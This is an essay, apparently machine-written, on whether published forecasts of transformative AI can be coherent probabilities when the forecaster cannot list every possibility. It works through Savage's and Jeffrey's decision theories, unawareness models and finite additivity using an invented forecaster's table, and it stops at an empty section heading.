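# Whether Forecasts of Transformative AI Can Be Coherent Probabilities When the Possibilities Cannot All Be Listed

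## What timeline forecasts say and what coherence asks of them

A timeline forecast gives the probability that a defined level of AI will arrive by each of several dates. Researchers, grantmakers and forecasting groups publish these forecasts, and many of them mean the figures as credences, which are a person's degrees of belief in propositions, written as numbers from 0 to 1. Bayesian decision theory, the standard theory of rational belief and choice under uncertainty, treats credences as probabilities that a reasoner revises as evidence comes in. The theory starts from a list of the ways the world might be. Nobody has that list for AI, because the arrival date will depend on inventions, laws, accidents and political reactions, including some that no one has thought of yet. People therefore dispute whether the published figures can be credences in the theory's sense.

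A public exchange in the autumn of 2022 illustrates the two positions. Nick Beckstead, then at the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund attached to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for work that changed the fund's assumptions about AI. He put the probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do the work people do) at 20% by January 1, 2043 and 60% by January 1, 2100. In *AGI timelines ignore the social factor at their peril*, an entry for the prize, Trevor Klee wrote that he did not really understand how anyone could attach an "exact numeric probability" to such an event when so many assumptions go into it. Klee had studied geosciences, and he held the fund to the standard of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). He pointed out that climate scientists argue at length over which assumptions a forecaster must state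 in advance, how probable those assumptions are, which models to admit and how to update them. The IPCC covers all of this before it gives a probability.

Klee's charge that the fund had explained nothing was too strong. Beckstead had listed his grounds, including the researcher Tom Davidson's starting estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, continued progress in hardware and algorithms, and a very wide guess about how much computation AGI would need. But he had also written that he trusted his probabilities more than the model behind them, which is close to Klee's complaint.

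Beckstead answered in the comments on Klee's blog. He granted that his figures were inexact and less scientific than the IPCC's, and described the exercise as "thoughtfully explaining your bets". He compared it to valuing a start-up with no revenue yet, such as the fusion company Helion Energy. An investor cannot make such a valuation fully reproducible, yet would buy at some prices and sell at others, with some in between. Klee replied that start-up investors have to guess because they are short of time and few people can see the information. The fund had money and, he thought, twenty years, so it could hire twenty postdocs for six months and at least make the existing lines of reasoning reproducible. Beckstead did not believe that this would bring the subject close to the IPCC's standard.

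Klee also complained that Beckstead had left something out, and neither man's remedy addresses that. The reasons Beckstead gave were all technical. Klee thought that public backlash could delay AGI by decades, as it had delayed nuclear power. Construction of nuclear plants peaked worldwide in 1979, the year of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and the United States authorised no new reactor between then and 2012. Klee therefore told the fund to cut its 20% to 2%. A reader asked how sure Klee would have to be. Suppose that a serious incident is 95% likely to come before AGI does, and that such an incident removes 95% of the chance of AGI by 2043. The original probability is then multiplied by 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0975, which reduces 20% to just under 2%. Klee accepted this reading of his argument. The calculation is easy, but nobody could have done it until someone named backlash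 as a factor. Beckstead had left some room for unnamed factors, because the part of his forecast beyond 2100 included "reasons it's hard that I haven't thought of".

### The event in question

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, has used the term since 2016. Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* reports that most people who encountered the definition thought it meant something much smaller, on the scale suggested by talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". To correct this misunderstanding, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. The change after the industrial revolution is much larger on those charts than the effects of the Black Death or the two world wars.

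Even with the scale understood, the definition leaves much open. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* reports that some writers use the term for changes like those brought by electricity or the internal combustion engine, while others reserve it for changes like the agricultural revolution. Their 2019 paper, *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, says it is far from obvious what a change comparable to the industrial revolution would involve.

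Most definitions of AGI describe what a system can do, not how it affects the world. *AGI*, an overview by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists several, including the one in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Others set an economic threshold, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% annual growth in the world economy. Beckstead combined the two approaches, counting as AGI any AI that transforms the world as deeply as would computer programs that could do every job a human can do for $25 an hour or less.

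Careful forecasters therefore name a narrower milestone. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky meant systems that can automate essentially all the human activities that speed up science and technology. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), asked when most of its panel would agree that a commercial system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones, assuming that nobody substantially slows development on purpose. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that other people use "timelines" to mean the time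 until human decisions can no longer alter the outcome. Forecasts of these different events can be decades apart without contradicting each other. A forecast that assumes no slowdown also leaves open how likely a slowdown is.

### The forecast as a set of credences

Forecasters usually give the cumulative probability that the milestone will have arrived by each date. In 2021, Karnofsky gave a probability of more than 10% for arrival by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Subtracting each figure from the next gives the probability of arrival between the two dates, which is about 17% for 2060 to 2100. The remaining third is the probability that the milestone arrives after 2100 or never.

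Beckstead also described his forecast as a curve. He gave each year up to 2100 a probability, with about twice as much at the beginning as at the end. This description agrees with his figures, since a straight line that falls by half between late 2022 and 2100, with 60% of the probability under it, puts a little under 20% before 2043.

An invented forecaster, whose figures are also invented, will illustrate the remaining terms. She is forecasting transformative AI and has settled on a test for whether it has arrived.

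| Arrival of transformative AI | Credence (illustrative) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2035 | 60% | 60% |
| 2036 to 2050 | 22% | 82% |
| Later or never | 18% | 100% |

In decision theory, a state describes one way the world might be, in every respect that matters to the decision. In one state, chip production doubles, no government intervenes and transformative AI arrives in 2031. In another, a war destroys the leading chip factories and transformative AI arrives in 2044. The state space is the set of all states the reasoner takes into account. An event is a set of states. For example, the event "transformative AI arrives by the end of 2035" is the set of all states in which it arrives by then, by whatever route. The three rows of the table form a partition of the state space, which means they divide it into events of which exactly one must be true.

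Her credences are coherent if they obey the rules of probability. No credence can be negative, a certain event gets 1, and the credence that either of two mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their credences. So if she gives 0.60 to the first row and 0.22 to the second, she must give 0.82 to arrival by the end of 2050 and 0.18 to no arrival by then. If she instead gave 0.30 to no arrival by then, her credences over the whole partition would add up to 1.12. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences between actions meet certain conditions will choose as if guided by credences that obey these rules.

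A partition must cover every possibility, and it is easy to leave some out. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of AI experts* objected to a question that offered three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress, but no "none of these" option. Respondents can still make their answers add up to 100%, for example by picking the scenario closest to what they expect. But then an answer of 30% for "slow progress" is no longer a credence that the slow scenario will happen as described.

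The invented forecaster has avoided that mistake, since "later or never" takes in whatever the other two rows leave out. Her list of dates is complete. Her list of states is another matter. For a finite state space the rules give

P(E) = Σ P(s), summed over every state s in E,

so that her 60% should equal the total of her credences in all the particular ways the world could reach transformative AI by the end of 2035. She did not get to 60% by adding them up, and could not have. Some of those ways run through developments for which there is as yet no word.

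### Uncertainty, ambiguity and unawareness

A single percentage can cover three different kinds of ignorance. The easiest to deal with is uncertainty in the ordinary sense. A player who needs a six in a board game knows that the die has six faces and that each has a one in six chance, but not which face will come up.

Someone who buys a second-hand washing machine from a stranger knows that it will either last the year or break down, but has no good reason to put the chance of a breakdown at 5% rather than 40%. This is usually called ambiguity, and AI forecasters face it constantly. *Views on when AGI comes* expresses a dislike of giving probabilities, partly because a single figure mixes matters the writer had models of with matters the writer didn't. One example is how many people will be doing original research relevant to AGI in fifteen years. The writer had listed this as a question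 that affects the date of AGI, but had no idea of the answer.

A person is unaware of a possibility when they don't have it in mind at all, which is different from considering it and thinking it unlikely. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, a short book on the subject, Steele and Stefánsson describe someone who compares careers by pay, hours, prestige and social benefit and never thinks about health. They count a person as aware of a possibility only if the person could factor it into the decision at hand without more evidence or reflection. Unawareness therefore includes both forgetting something familiar and lacking the concept of it. Their example of lacking the concept is Iceland, which built its first hydropower plant in 1904, when it could have imported coal instead. Nobody considered how the choice would affect the country's contribution to climate change, although that is now one of the best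 reasons for having chosen hydropower.

Another of their examples has the form of a forecast. In the 1920s Australia had to decide whether to release a moth that might eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. In their simplified version, a conservationist considers two states, one in which the moth eats the cactus and one in which it does not, and these look like a complete partition. She has not considered that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself. The moth did eradicate the cactus, but other introductions of this kind in Australia ended badly. The gap is hard for her to notice because the two states do cover every possibility for the cactus. But within each state the moth might or might not eat native plants, and that difference matters to the decision. In much the same way, the invented forecaster's three rows cover all the dates but can leave out differences within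 each row that matter.

Different kinds of ignorance have different remedies. Repair records for washing machines of the same model would narrow the buyer's range of 5% to 40%, but more data on pay and hours won't make the person choosing a career think of health. Outsiders often cannot tell which kind of ignorance a forecaster has. Klee accused Beckstead of overlooking public backlash, then admitted in the comments that he had no idea whether Beckstead had considered it and given it a probability of zero. Unawareness can also be partial. Steele and Stefánsson point out that people can predict that they will become aware of more possibilities, though never which ones. Beckstead's allowance for reasons he had not thought of is such a prediction.

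### Consistency, accuracy and meaning

Steele and Stefánsson call decision theory a theory of internal consistency. If the conservationist has a credence of 0.9 that the moth will eat the cactus, she must have a credence of 0.1 that it will not in order to be consistent. She can meet this requirement whether or not 0.9 is a sensible figure.

Coherence leaves room for widely different answers to the prize question. FTX went bankrupt before the Future Fund could pay out, and in 2023 Schukraft and Favaloro, in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, asked the question about 2043 again with a similar definition of AGI. According to Open Philanthropy, the judges' credences ranged from about 10% to about 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, entered an estimate below 1%, which they reached by multiplying the probabilities of a series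 of necessary steps. All of these people may have been coherent. How accurate they were depends on what happens by 2043, but the outcome will only partly settle it. If AGI arrives in 2040, the judge at 45% will look better than the entrants below 1%, but neither had ruled it out.

Neither consistency nor accuracy settles whether the numbers mean anything while the list of possibilities is incomplete. Beckstead took his figures to be fair betting odds. On that reading, 20% means that he would be about equally willing to take either side of a bet at four to one against AGI by 2043. The bet pays out according to the date, whatever development brings AGI about, so it seems to need no list of developments. But anyone setting the odds has to weigh the ways AGI might come early or late, and it is not obvious how much weight to give to ways they have never thought of. Suppose a colleague mentions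 a development the invented forecaster had missed, and she lowers her 60% to 45%. She may say that she has learned something and changed her mind, as Bayesians do. Or the 60% may never have been her belief about when transformative AI will arrive, but only about when it would arrive if there were no possibilities beyond those she had considered.

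## What Savage's theory needs before it yields a probability

The usual argument for coherence is that incoherent credences can cost money. Suppose the invented forecaster gave 60% to transformative AI arriving by the end of 2035 and 50% to its not arriving by then. Treat each credence as the price at which she would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the proposition is true. She would pay $1.10 for both tickets, and exactly one would pay out, so she would lose $0.10 either way. If her credences were 60% and 30%, a bookmaker could buy both tickets from her for $0.90 and collect $1. A set of bets that loses money whatever happens is called a Dutch book, and she can avoid one here only if her two prices add up to $1.

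Vaden Masrani, in *The Credence Assumption*, objects that the argument works only on people who already have credences. People don't have to express uncertainty as a single number, and someone who doesn't do so has no prices for a bookmaker to exploit. The economist Ken Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, points out that the argument also assumes the bettor is always ready to take one side or the other of any bet. A forecaster who takes neither side loses nothing, and Binmore doubts that any financier or industrialist has ever felt bound to take one.

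Bayesians can answer that the bets only expose a contradiction already in her opinions. If she thinks $0.60 and $0.50 are fair prices for the two tickets, she values a guaranteed dollar at $1.10, even if no one ever bets with her. They can add that declining is also a choice. A foundation asked to fund a ten-year research programme either pays for it or doesn't, and each decision makes sense on some view of how soon AI will arrive. This answers Binmore's point better than Masrani's. People can't avoid choosing, but it doesn't follow that their choices rest on a number. Savage's theory is meant to fill that gap by deriving credences from choices alone.

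### States, consequences and acts

Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954, second edition 1972) introduces its terms with the example of an omelette. Someone has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and a cook must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs lost |
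| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, a good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

The columns are states, and the cells are consequences, which Savage defines as anything that may happen to the person. Each row is an act, formally a function f that assigns a consequence f(s) to every state s.

The cook might not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette. In that case, Savage writes, the table should have four states, one for each combination of whether the egg is good or rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelette. Adding states in this way handles any doubt the cook has in mind, but not doubts that have not occurred to the cook, which a forecaster of AI also has to worry about.

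Savage then lays down seven axioms about a person's preferences between acts. In plain words:

- P1. Of any two acts, she prefers one or is indifferent, and her preferences never run in a circle.
- P2. If two acts have the same consequences in some of the states, those states make no difference to her choice between them.
- P3. If she prefers one consequence to another, she still prefers it on learning that some event has happened, unless she regards that event as virtually impossible.
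- P4. If she would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, she would do so whatever the prize.
- P5. She is not indifferent between everything.
- P6. If she prefers one act to another, she can divide the states into a finite number of events so unlikely that changing what either act yields in any one of them would not alter her preference.
- P7. If she likes an act no better than any of the consequences another act could have, she likes it no better than that other act. The same holds with "better" replaced by "worse".

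P2 comes from Savage's sure-thing principle. In his example, a businessman is thinking of buying a property just before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without waiting for the result.

The forecaster can apply the principle to her three rows. One contract pays her $100 if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2035 and nothing if it arrives between 2036 and 2050. Another pays nothing in the first case and $200 in the second. If AI arrives after 2050 or never, both pay the same amount. The first two rows contribute $60 to the expected value of the first contract and $44 to that of the second. Under P2, the shared payment must not affect her choice, whether it is nothing or a million dollars. But such payments do affect people's choices. The French economist Maurice Allais gave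 Savage a set of choices, and Savage's answers were inconsistent. As Binmore tells the story, Savage revised his answers and kept the axiom.

### How the choices produce a number

Savage proved that a person who satisfies all seven axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility, where utility is a numerical measure of how good a consequence is for her. For an act with a finite number of possible consequences,

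expected utility of f = Σ P(f has consequence x) × u(x), summed over those consequences,

and she prefers one act to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. Her preferences allow only one probability P.

We can infer P from her choices between bets, so she never has to state it. Suppose she will toss a coin ten times and considers all 1,024 possible sequences of heads and tails equally likely. She chooses between a prize if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2035 and the same prize if the coin produces one of r sequences named in advance. If she prefers the bet on AI when r is 614 and the bet on the coin when r is 615, her credence lies between 614/1,024 and 615/1,024, or between 59.96% and 60.06%. More tosses would narrow the interval. Savage defines the probability as the limit of this kind of process, and P6 guarantees that there are events small enough to continue it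 indefinitely.

The procedure yields a probability only for someone whose preferences satisfy the axioms, and the axioms cover far more than bets on dates. It may therefore need a list of the routes by which AI might arrive, even though those routes aren't part of the procedure itself.

P1 applies to every act, meaning every function from states to consequences, however odd. *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) notes that a person can normally choose only a few of these acts, but that Savage thought it reasonable for an ideally rational person to be able to compare any two. *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) points out how demanding this is when there are infinitely many states. It also explains that the requirement can't simply be dropped, because Savage's method of proof fails unless the person can rank every act with finitely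 many consequences. To separate the person's beliefs from their desires, the theory has to attach the same prize first to one event and then to another, for any prize and any pair of events.

Some of the resulting acts are impossible. For example, one act on Savage's list has the consequence "she works until seventy in a profession that AI has left untouched" in every state, including one in which AI took over all the professions in 2031. She would have to rank this act against the others although nobody could perform it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected to acts of this kind. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, illustrates the objection with someone who might take a bus to an appointment. They may believe they can make it true that they will be on time if traffic is light and late if it is heavy. They don't believe they can make it true that they will be late if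 traffic is light and on time if it is heavy, but Savage's theory counts that as an act too.

The value of the prizes causes a more practical difficulty. P3 only forbids her preferences between consequences to reverse from one state to another. Reading a credence off a bet requires more than that, namely that winning be worth equally much in every state. Suppose a dollar is worth half as much to her once transformative AI has arrived, perhaps because most things have become cheap and she has little left to buy. At a price of p for a $1 ticket on arrival by 2035, she stands to gain 1 − p if it arrives and to lose p if it doesn't. With a credence of 0.60 she finds the bet fair when

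0.60 × ½ × (1 − p) = 0.40 × p,

which makes p about 0.43. A bookmaker who took her price for her credence would put it at 43%. Anyone who explains a forecast of AI as fair betting odds, as Beckstead did, has to deal with this.

Savage's solution is to describe consequences more fully. In his example, someone going on a picnic must choose between buying a bathing suit and buying a tennis racket, and the better choice depends on whether there is water nearby. So Savage doesn't count owning a racket as a consequence. A consequence is something like sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while one's friends swim, and its value doesn't depend on where the picnic is because the description already includes that. But as Bradley points out, the states must then be equally detailed, or they won't determine which consequence follows. So although the bet on 2035 seemed to need no list of developments,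 she needs one to judge what her winnings would be worth.

### Small worlds and the grand world

Savage knew that nobody could draw up such a table for a whole life. He contrasted two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its extreme, the first would mean choosing a single policy now for the rest of your life, in every detail and for every state of the world. He called this "utterly ridiculous" and said people can't even plan a picnic or play chess that way. The second means tackling simpler problems, each in a world small enough for a person to look before leaping. He had no general rule for choosing these small worlds and thought it a matter of judgement and experience.

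Binmore takes this to mean that Savage restricted the theory to small worlds, and describes how a person in such a world forms her probabilities. She imagines every piece of news she might ever receive and judges by intuition what she would believe after receiving it. These judgments will probably contradict one another, so she adjusts them until they are consistent. She has a prior probability, the one she holds before any news arrives, only after making these adjustments. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, merely saves her from remembering all the judgments.

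Suppose the forecaster considers one possible piece of news, an international moratorium on training larger models by the end of 2028. Her gut feeling is that the moratorium has a 25% chance, and that transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2035 if the moratorium happens and an 80% chance if it doesn't. These imply an overall chance of 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.65, which contradicts her estimate of 60%. On reflection she raises the chance of a moratorium to about one in three, which brings the total down to 60%. In Binmore's account she must check and adjust her estimates this way for all possible news. In a large world she can't, because she doesn't know what the news might be about. If something she never considered then happens, Binmore doesn't think it irrational for her to start her reasoning over, even if the result disagrees with Bayes' rule. He argues that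 applying the rule anyway is like applying flat geometry to the surface of the earth.

Others read Savage similarly. His son says in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020) that his father meant the axiomatic approach only for small worlds. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Are rational actor models "rational" outside small worlds?*, use the design of an aircraft's flight control system as an example of a large-world problem. They contrast it with finding the tin can that holds 12 ounces of soup using the least metal, which geometry can solve.

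Savage's own text supports part of this. He calls the task of choosing a policy for a whole life at once ridiculous, but he does not say this of the theory, and he goes on to argue that looking before one leaps is the proper subject of the rest of the book. The passage also does not describe anyone imagining future news and adjusting their beliefs to fit. Binmore offers that part as his own reading and supports it with a summary of Savage's views that Luce and Raiffa published in 1957. His reading agrees with other things Savage wrote. Savage said he would use the axioms mainly to police his own decisions, and that when he found that three of his preferences were circular, he felt uncomfortable and could easily reverse one.

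Bradley, by contrast, holds that Savage designed the theory for the "grand world", in which states and consequences include everything that matters to the person, and then asked when it could also serve for a coarser description. This fits a later chapter of Savage's book, where each state of a small world is a set of grand-world states. Earlier in the book, Savage explains that a smaller world ignores some distinctions between states without leaving any states out. The forecaster's three rows do the same, so even a development nobody has thought of falls into one of them.

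This looks like good news for her, but Savage attached a condition. He calls a small world a microcosm if it satisfies the axioms and also gives events the same probabilities as the grand world does. It may satisfy all seven axioms and still give different ones, and then he calls it a pseudo-microcosm. The probability Q that she would find in it is

Q(B) = P(B) × (expected gain from winning the prize, given B) ÷ (expected gain overall),

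where P is the grand-world probability. In the example of the dollar that loses half its value, Q for arrival by 2035 is 0.60 × 0.5 ÷ 0.70, the same 43% as before. A forecaster who looked only at dates, coin tosses and sums of money could be perfectly coherent at 43% and have no means of noticing the other figure.

Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled by a pseudo-microcosm, but he admitted that he had no usable test for one and called this "ground for caution". His example of a safe case is a lottery, because the numbers drawn don't affect what a thousand dollars is worth to the winner. The arrival of transformative AI, by contrast, would change the value of almost any prize.

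The forecaster can't show that the theory supports her 60% on either reading. If Binmore is right, she can't use the theory, because she can't examine all the news in advance. If Bradley is right, she may use it for a coarse description, provided that a finer one would leave her 60% unchanged, but she can't check this without finer descriptions, which she doesn't have.

### Jeffrey's version

Jeffrey's theory needs less. Beliefs and desires both have propositions as their objects, such as "transformative AI arrives by the end of 2035" or "the foundation funds the programme", and there is no separate stock of consequences. An act is a proposition that the person can make true at will, so the impossible acts disappear. In Bradley's presentation the value of an act A is

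V(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ given A) × U(A, Sᵢ), summed over the possible states Sᵢ,

where U(A, Sᵢ) is the utility of doing A when Sᵢ is the case. (Bradley notes that causal decision theorists object to using ordinary conditional probabilities here.) The value of a dollar may now differ from state to state. The act may also change the probabilities of the states, which Savage did not allow. That matters for AI, because a government considering a moratorium expects its decision to affect the date.

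Propositions suit a timeline forecast much better than Savage's states. "Transformative AI arrives by the end of 2035" is true if it arrives by then, whatever the route. The forecaster can give this proposition a probability without describing any state in full.

To act on the forecast, she also needs to know how good or bad arrival by 2035 would be. That depends on how it comes about, so its value is an average over the ways it could happen, weighted by their probabilities, including ways she has not thought of. Bradley, who builds his own theory on Jeffrey's, says Bayesian theory applies to people who are aware of all their options and every relevant possibility, and who can judge precisely how probable and desirable these are. He considers the theory inapplicable, though not false, where people can't represent their problem this way.

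### Unawareness inside a state space

Under a few natural assumptions, the state space can't be repaired by adding the forecaster's ignorance to it. Economists already model knowledge by recording, for each state, which events a person knows to have happened. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that under those assumptions the states can't also record which events she is unaware of.

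Their example is a person who is having a house built and doesn't foresee that city regulations might forbid the driveway he wants. The economist Oliver Hart had reported this oversight about his own house. Write K(E) for the set of states in which the owner knows that E is true, U(E) for the set in which he is unaware of E, ¬ for "not", and S for the set of all states. The assumptions are:

- If he is unaware of E, he doesn't know E, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know it.
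- He never knows that he is unaware of E in particular.
- If he is unaware of E, he is also unaware of being unaware of it.
- He always knows S, which means he knows that one of the states in the space is the true one.

Now suppose that in some state he is unaware of the regulations. Then he is also unaware of that unawareness. By the first assumption, applied to the unawareness itself, he doesn't know that he doesn't know about it. But he doesn't know about it in any state at all, so "he doesn't know about it" is true throughout S, and he always knows S. So he does know that he doesn't know, which is a contradiction. In symbols,

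U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(S) = ∅.

For every event E, there is no state in which the owner is unaware of E. Replacing the fourth assumption with the assumption that he knows whatever follows from the things he knows doesn't help much, because being unaware of even one event would then mean that he knows nothing at all. Dekel and colleagues attribute the result to the usual models' assumption that he fully understands the state space, which someone who is unaware of a possibility can't do. They accept that he can know there is something he is unaware of, as long as he can't say which event it is.

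Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, reply that the proof needs the assumptions to hold in every state of the model. Some states only represent what a person considers possible, and the arguments for the assumptions don't apply to those. They construct a three-state model in which the assumptions hold in the one state that represents the real situation, and the person is unaware of something in that state. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, rejects the fourth assumption as stated and revises it.

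Fritz and Lederman then prove another impossibility result, which needs only the real state. If whoever is aware of "not p" is aware of p, and whoever is aware of "p and q" is aware of both parts, then in a standard model a person who is aware of anything is aware of everything. They avoid this conclusion by distinguishing attending to a possibility, having the concepts to conceive of it, and being able to process it. For two of these, they argue, someone can be aware of "p and q" without being aware of each part. The conclusion looks hardest to avoid when awareness means having the concepts, since anyone who can conceive of a conjunction can presumably conceive of both parts. Lacking the concepts is also the kind of unawareness most likely to affect a forecast about technology several decades ahead.

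The dispute is about what an onlooker can write down about the forecaster, so even if Fritz and Lederman are right, the forecaster herself can't use their model to list the possibilities she is missing.

*Preference-Based Unawareness* (Schipper 2011) gives a test, based on a person's choices, for whether she has dismissed a possibility or never thought of it. An event is null for her if changing what acts yield in that event never affects her preferences. She is unaware of the event if both it and its negation are null for her. For example, an investment contract might have a clause in small print that pays one sum if a court orders a company to destroy its best model and another sum if no court does. An investor who has considered such an order and given it probability zero doesn't care about the first sum but does care about the second, which she expects to receive. An investor who has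 never thought of such an order, and has not read the clause, is indifferent to changes in either sum.

In Savage's theory, an event and its negation can't both be null. If they were, every event would be null and the person would be indifferent between all acts, which P5 rules out. Both would also have probability zero, but their probabilities must add up to one. Schipper therefore uses several state spaces with poorer and richer vocabularies, so that an event can be missing from the space in which the person thinks. The test might have settled Klee's doubt about whether Beckstead had considered a public backlash, but it is awkward to run because asking someone about the clause makes her aware of it.

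### Infinitely many years

Savage's axioms require probabilities to be only finitely additive, so the addition rule for mutually exclusive events need hold only for a finite number of them. Countable additivity extends the rule to an infinite sequence of events, such as transformative AI arriving in 2027, in 2028, and so on without end.

Finite additivity allows someone to be certain that transformative AI will arrive in some year while giving each year a probability of zero. The probability that it arrives by any given date is then also zero. Countable additivity rules this out, because it requires the probabilities of all the years to sum to one, and an infinite sum of zeros is zero.

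The invented forecaster could run into a milder form of the problem in her last row. Say she divides the 18% for "later or never" into 10% for some year after 2050 and 8% for never. If she accepts only finite additivity, she can assign zero probability to each year after 2050. Her cumulative probability of arrival would then stay at 82% from 2050 on, although she gives 92% to arrival at some time. With countable additivity, the total must approach 92%. Binmore assumes countable additivity and says that nothing significant in his argument depends on it.

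A recent forum post, *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, uses this gap to criticise Savage's theory. One act dominates another if it is better in every state. Suppose the person who is certain of arrival but gives each year a probability of zero is offered a free contract. It gives her one unit of utility if AI arrives in the first year, half a unit if in the second, a third if in the third, and so on. She is better off with the contract whatever the year. But the first thousand years together have probability zero, and after them the contract is worth less than a thousandth of a unit. The same reasoning applies to any finite number of years, so the contract's expected utility is smaller than any positive number and must be zero. Refusing the contract therefore has the same expected utility as accepting it. The axioms don't make her prefer the dominated act, but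 they let her choose it and still count as maximising expected utility.

Savage derived a dominance principle from his axioms. According to *On rereading Savage* (2021), it is equivalent to P3 given P1 and P2. But Savage's principle compares acts over a finite partition, and the example needs an infinite one. Wakker and Stinchcombe had found related cases in the 1990s. The post, which draws on joint work with Jingni Yang, proves that the defect occurs in every probability that Savage's theorem can produce when the states form an infinite sequence. The proof needs an additional axiom of set theory for larger infinite spaces. *Savage Without Monotonicity*, a 2026 conference paper, lists several assumptions that would block the construction, including countable additivity, an explicit dominance axiom and a restricted set of acts.

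A forecaster who names a few dates and bets for a few prizes will never meet this problem. But the problem counts against the idea that Savage's theory is beyond criticism when applied to all conceivable acts, and the proof needs that wide range of acts to produce a unique probability.

### Which requirements the forecast meets

The forecaster's credences over her dates obey the rules of probability, and a bookmaker can't exploit them. If Savage's theorem applied, they would also be the only probabilities that fit her choices. She isn't entitled to claim this, because the theorem assumes preferences and descriptions she doesn't have.

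| Requirement | Does the invented forecast meet it? |
|---|---|
| Credences over the dates are never negative and add up to 1 | Yes: 60%, 22% and 18% |
| Sure-thing principle (P2) for bets on the three rows | Yes, provided she disregards payments that two bets have in common |
| Events as unlikely as she pleases (P6) | Yes, once she includes coin tosses among the things she bets on |
| Countable additivity | Savage doesn't require it, but she can adopt it for the years after 2050 |
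| States that do not depend on her acts | Yes if she is a bystander, no if her decisions could change the date; Jeffrey's theory drops the requirement |
| A preference or indifference between any two conceivable acts (P1) | No: she can rank bets on dates, but not acts that depend on developments she has never considered |
| States that leave out nothing relevant | No |
| Prizes worth the same in every state | Not if they are sums of money |
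| Every piece of possible news examined in advance (Binmore's reading) | No |
| The same probabilities under a finer description (Bradley's reading) | Nobody can tell without having the finer description |

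## Writing the forecast down and testing it for consistency

Because the invented forecaster divides the future only by date, one of her three rows will come true whatever happens. Any three non-negative numbers that add up to 1 therefore give her a coherent forecast. With three rows she can describe eight events: each row alone, each pair of rows, all three, and none. Her illustrative credences of 60%, 22% and 18% determine all eight probabilities by addition. If a colleague mentions in 2028 a development she had never considered, she can split the first row into a part where it happens and a part where it doesn't, and divide its 60% into 50% and 10%, or 5% and 55%. She can split the other rows the same way. Probability theory guarantees that anyone with coherent credences over a coarse partition can extend them to a finer one without changing the old figures.

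The guarantee also holds for someone who picked the three numbers at random. It doesn't show how to divide the 60%, or whether she would still want it to be 60% after thinking about the new development. It also assumes that the rows have clear boundaries.

### What would count as arrival

Exactly one row of the table is true only if there is a fact about when transformative AI arrived. Suppose that by 2034 AI systems design most new drugs and materials, but regulators approve them at the old pace and the world economy grows no faster than before. In 2047 the approvals catch up, and output doubles in six years. One historian might date the arrival to 2034 and another to 2047, and those dates fall in different rows. Systems that nobody foresaw are especially likely to cause such disputes, because people write definitions with the systems they can imagine in mind.

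The forecaster can fix a test in advance, such as that transformative AI arrives in the first year in which world output grows by 10% or more. This defines the rows precisely, but she is now forecasting growth statistics. Recovery from a war could produce such a year even if AI contributed nothing, and AI might change the world mostly in ways that economic statistics miss. She can write exceptions only for the cases she thinks of.

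She could also leave the decision to judges who will have seen the system. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in a survey conducted between April 20 and May 11 and published in June 2026. It asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a system must beat the 90th-percentile professional of 2025, though it may fall short on up to a tenth of an occupation's useful non-physical tasks. A footnote to the announcement instead describes the milestone as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks, which is a stricter standard. A later vote can settle that kind of ambiguity, but the panel's answers are then credences about the vote. To get a credence about AGI from them, a reader has to allow for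 the chance that the panel gets it wrong.

Forecasts can change greatly with the definition used. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 50% chance that "advanced AI" would exist by 2060. In a follow-up survey, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. The follow-up counted as AGI any scenario in which cheap AI can fully substitute for human labour or AI drives a comparably profound change.

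### Tests for a single forecast

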